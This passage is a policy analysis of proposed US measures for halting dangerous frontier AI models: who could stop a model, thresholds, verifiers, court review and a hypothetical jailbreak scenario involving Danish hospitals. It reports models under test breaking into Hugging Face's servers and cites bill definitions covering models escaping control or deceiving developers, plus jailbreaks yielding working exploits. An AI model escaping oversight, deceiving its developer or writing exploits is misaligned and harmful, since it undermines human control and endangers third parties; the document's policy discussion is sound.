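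The table adds three proposals from outside Congress.

| Proposal | What triggers control | Who could stop a model | Who would lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Heavy use of computing in training, by a large developer | Commerce Secretary | Potentially everyone |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Commerce Department, by withholding approval | Everyone, before launch |
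| SAFE AI Act draft | Failure to meet federal standards, or an immediate danger | Commerce Secretary | Potentially everyone |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to cause catastrophic harm | Homeland Security Secretary | Potentially everyone |
| Export control under 0Y521 | A published technical threshold | Commerce Department | Foreign users, perhaps except Canadians |
| Center for American Progress | A risk to national security | The president, temporarily, subject to the courts | Depends on the order |
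| Dario Amodei's plan | Risky training, or a much stronger model | The government | Mainly the developer's own researchers |

### What would count as dangerous

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model might contribute by helping someone develop a cyberweapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

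A computing limit is a poor measure of hacking ability. GLM-5.3 would probably fall below the limit in China's draft export rules, and a similar American model would probably fall below the same limit in the bill. If algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations with a quarter as many sixteen months later. The official in charge would have to lower the limit to keep up, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July text only allows raising it.

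The July text's definition is also relevant to June's dispute over whether to compare a model with its rivals. It excludes risks from information that people can get in similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is also a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic therefore could not have used this exclusion by showing that GPT-5.5 gave the same answers as Fable 5. That seems sensible, since otherwise developers could justify each new model by pointing to the one before it. But help with a cyberweapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and Anthropic could have argued that any answer customers can get from GPT-5.5 is public.

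The July text also would not have covered the event that started the June crisis, a jailbreak that researchers found before anyone misused it. The text lists four kinds of "critical safety incident": theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

Anthropic has proposed a narrower trigger. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft that uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion but would let the government block a model only if the danger was also imminent. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to report such a danger to Commerce within 72 hours of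 finishing an assessment.

Under that rule, officials would have struggled to justify withdrawing Fable 5 over what Amazon's researchers had found. The draft favours competitiveness, and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible and says it has advocated them openly since June. Hashim's argument is more convincing for hacking ability, because officials can rarely show that an attack is imminent until someone is preparing one.

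The Commerce Department could publish a threshold without waiting for Congress. Its export-control list has a temporary category, 0Y521, for new items that officials want to control before they settle on a permanent entry. Mayer Brown suggests using it for AI models once the department has identified the technical parameters of concern, so that every developer knows which models are covered.

Commerce has used this category for AI before. In January 2020 it added certain software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images, and required a licence to export it to any country except Canada. Such an entry lasts a year unless Commerce extends it. If a rule covering Fable 5 had made the same exception, the legal-software developer in Toronto could have kept using the model, though a colleague in Berlin could not.

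This approach puts national security first and gives American developers some certainty, but it hurts nearly every ally. It also doesn't settle whether remote use of a model counts as an export, unless a court accepts the Commerce Department's interpretation or Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act.

### Who would test the models

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts both rely on independent verification organisations. Under the July text of FRONTIER, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organisations after finding that they were independent of the AI industry. They would carry out full assessments only of developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in such spending would have to publish a safety plan, follow it and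 pay for a yearly audit.

In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends these limits as a way to spare smaller companies federal paperwork. Of the three Commerce bills, FRONTIER does the most for competitiveness.

Critics of the July bill object that companies would still write their own safety rules. In a September letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), dozens of groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked Senate leaders for mandatory government standards and compulsory, independent audits. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, which backed the bill, argues instead in a statement in Capitol Releases that detailed rules would not keep up with the technology. He prefers competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results.

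The hacking benchmarks support Freedman on one point, since GPT-6 Astra's perfect score would have made a standard based on ExploitBench useless within half a year. But competition could also reward lenient verifiers if developers choose who assesses them. Under the July text, which is meant to prevent this, a verifier loses its licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. A verifier worried about its licence might then recommend every fix it can think of, including ones that do little to protect the public.

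Verifiers would also find it hard to judge whether the expected benefits of a model that exploits vulnerabilities outweigh its catastrophic risks. For Claude Mythos Preview, they would have to compare the flaws defenders repair with the attacks criminals might carry out. Mosk had six months of public data on repairs and still could not tell whether attacks had become more or less common.

The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models against government standards before companies released them or used them internally. This would cover incidents like the one in July, when models under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, gives such escapes as a reason for it in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

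Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would be an obvious claimant after an incident like July's. The rule may do less about jailbreaks, because a criminal who tricks a model into writing an exploit intends the result.

SAFE puts security well ahead of competitiveness. Under it, CAISI could require companies to limit the growth of their models' abilities and maintain human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Chinese developers would not face these limits, and closed models' four-to-seven-month lead over open ones in hacking could shrink.

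The government would also need enough skilled evaluators. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and casts doubt on whether the Treasury has the expertise to lead. An evaluator who can judge a new exploit could probably earn much more in the private sector. The staffing shortage also affects the AI Kill Switch Act, since CISA belongs to the department that would order a shutdown.

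MONITOR combines outside testing with a requirement for approval, so it too favours security. A developer could lose months of sales if officials were slow, and companies that now stay out of the voluntary review would have to apply. Hashim and colleagues partly answer this objection by describing the bill as a formal version of what the administration already does. The largest developers would gain if approval came with published criteria, but the requirement would be a new burden for developers that have so far avoided review.

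In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff compares AI with social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves. He is glad that the biggest AI companies are asking for regulation, though others find their requests suspicious.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei asked for considerably more than Anthropic's draft bill had offered in October. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

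Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes its own regulation, usually to keep out competitors. Anthropic can afford compliance staff more easily than a start-up can. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. Their support is consistent with the danger being real, and also with the rules suiting all four companies.

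Whether Sacks is right depends largely on whom the rules would cover. Limits like those in the July FRONTIER text would exempt start-ups from the expensive duties. The waiting period would most burden the company with the strongest model, so a market leader trying to protect its position would be unlikely to ask for it. Sacks's charge fits the October draft better, because that draft would have narrowed the government's power to stop Anthropic's own products.

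The plan puts national security ahead of speed. The more serious objection to it is that waiting two to three months could use up much of a U.S. lead over China of only four to seven months. The loss would be smaller than those figures suggest, because a developer's staff could keep working on the next model during the wait, with help from its older models.

### How long a stop could last, and who could challenge it

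*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises Trump's June order for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass the courts. Is-informed letters, which are issued under the 2018 export act, are harder still to challenge. Courts can normally review an agency's final decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted decisions made under the export act from that law. A company that challenges a letter has to rely on narrower arguments, such as that officials exceeded their powers.

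The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models. Officials would have to disclose any restriction, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. Conner, who wrote the proposal, worries that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which his family had invested. The proposal mainly limits presidential power, but it also helps competitiveness because investors could see the grounds for a restriction.

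Conner wants the conditions to apply no matter which legal authority a president uses. Otherwise, if Congress passed a new procedure but left export letters as they are, officials could avoid the procedure by sending another letter.

The government can name the model, the legal basis and the length of a restriction without describing the jailbreak, and a judge can read secret evidence in private. These limits address a possible objection from officials, that disclosure might show attackers where the weakness is.

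Court review also has to be fast. Legion LegalTech sued 11 days after the June order, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before any ruling. An automatic time limit would probably have helped Legion more than a right to sue. If the order had expired after ten days unless officials renewed it with written reasons, they would have had to justify it on 22 June, four days before Lutnick made his first concession.

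An override by Congress would be a limited check on the president. Under the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress can't cancel an executive decision just by voting against it. It has to pass a measure that the president can veto, and a president who had just restricted a model would probably veto it. Congress could avoid this problem by giving every restriction an expiry date that only a new law could extend.

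A pre-release review needs a rule for what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. The Brennan Center asks what would follow if the present 30-day review ended with tests unfinished, or with officials and the developer still disagreeing over a fix. Under the voluntary framework, the developer can legally release the model but risks retaliation. A statute could treat a missed deadline as approval, which would put pressure on officials, or as refusal, which would put pressure on the company. For a model that can break into well-protected systems, refusal with one short extension seems safer, provided the developer can then go to court.

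The AI Kill Switch Act would ensure that AI models can technically be shut down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Homeland Security could use its power in certain emergencies. Closed models are easy to shut down, as events in June showed, but nobody can shut down a model whose weights have been published. A strict reading of the bill might therefore stop American companies from publishing the weights of their most powerful models, while attackers would still have the weights of Chinese models.

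Security experts argued in June's open letter that the shutdown had hurt defenders more than attackers. Their argument implies a principle of minimal restriction, under which officials should restrict only what would help an attacker, for as short a time as possible. This would protect allied users better than any of the powers in the bills to stop a whole model. The risk is that officials think a failure is narrower than it is, and an attacker finds the rest of it before they do.

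### A safeguard failure one week after release

Suppose an American developer releases a model whose hacking ability exceeds the government's threshold. Hospitals in Denmark got early access as trusted partners and now use it daily to check the software in their networks and medical devices. A week after the release, a university team reports a jailbreak that makes the model write working exploits for unknown flaws, often on the first try.

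If a published export control under 0Y521 were in place and courts accepted remote use as an export, the developer would know the threshold before launch and could obtain a licence for the Danish hospitals in advance. That would be a clear improvement on June. But the threshold measures the model's ability, which the jailbreak has not changed. Commerce could suspend the hospitals' licence, but they would lose the model while a criminal in Ohio went on using the jailbreak. To stop the criminal, officials would again have to negotiate by telephone to persuade the developer to fix the safeguards or withdraw the model.

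Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators would already be working at the company and know the model. They could test the jailbreak within hours and tell the Commerce Secretary how serious it is, so nobody would have to rely on a rival's phone call. If the danger was serious and immediate, the Secretary could halt the model, which would stop the criminal in Ohio but also cut off the Danish hospitals and every American one.

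A narrower order would be better for both countries. The developer could block requests for exploits and keep a scanning service like Claude Security running. The hospitals would lose some ability to test their defences but could continue repairing them. This works only if the jailbreak does not also bypass the new block, which the evaluators would have to check.

Even then, the hospitals would depend on an American official to choose the narrow order. Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate guarantees, such as consultation before a cut-off, which would give Denmark a say in that choice.

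### The prospects in Congress

In September, senators expected none of their AI bills to move soon, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was then preparing his own shutdown bill. The original FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version.

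Bills that have not passed by the time this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the new Congress, which may help the stricter proposals, but Trump could veto them. SAFE has one Republican backer so far.

Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government could stop a model but would lack the standards and evaluators meant to guide those orders. AISI estimated in the spring that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace continued, it would grow about fourteenfold in 18 months.

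Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.
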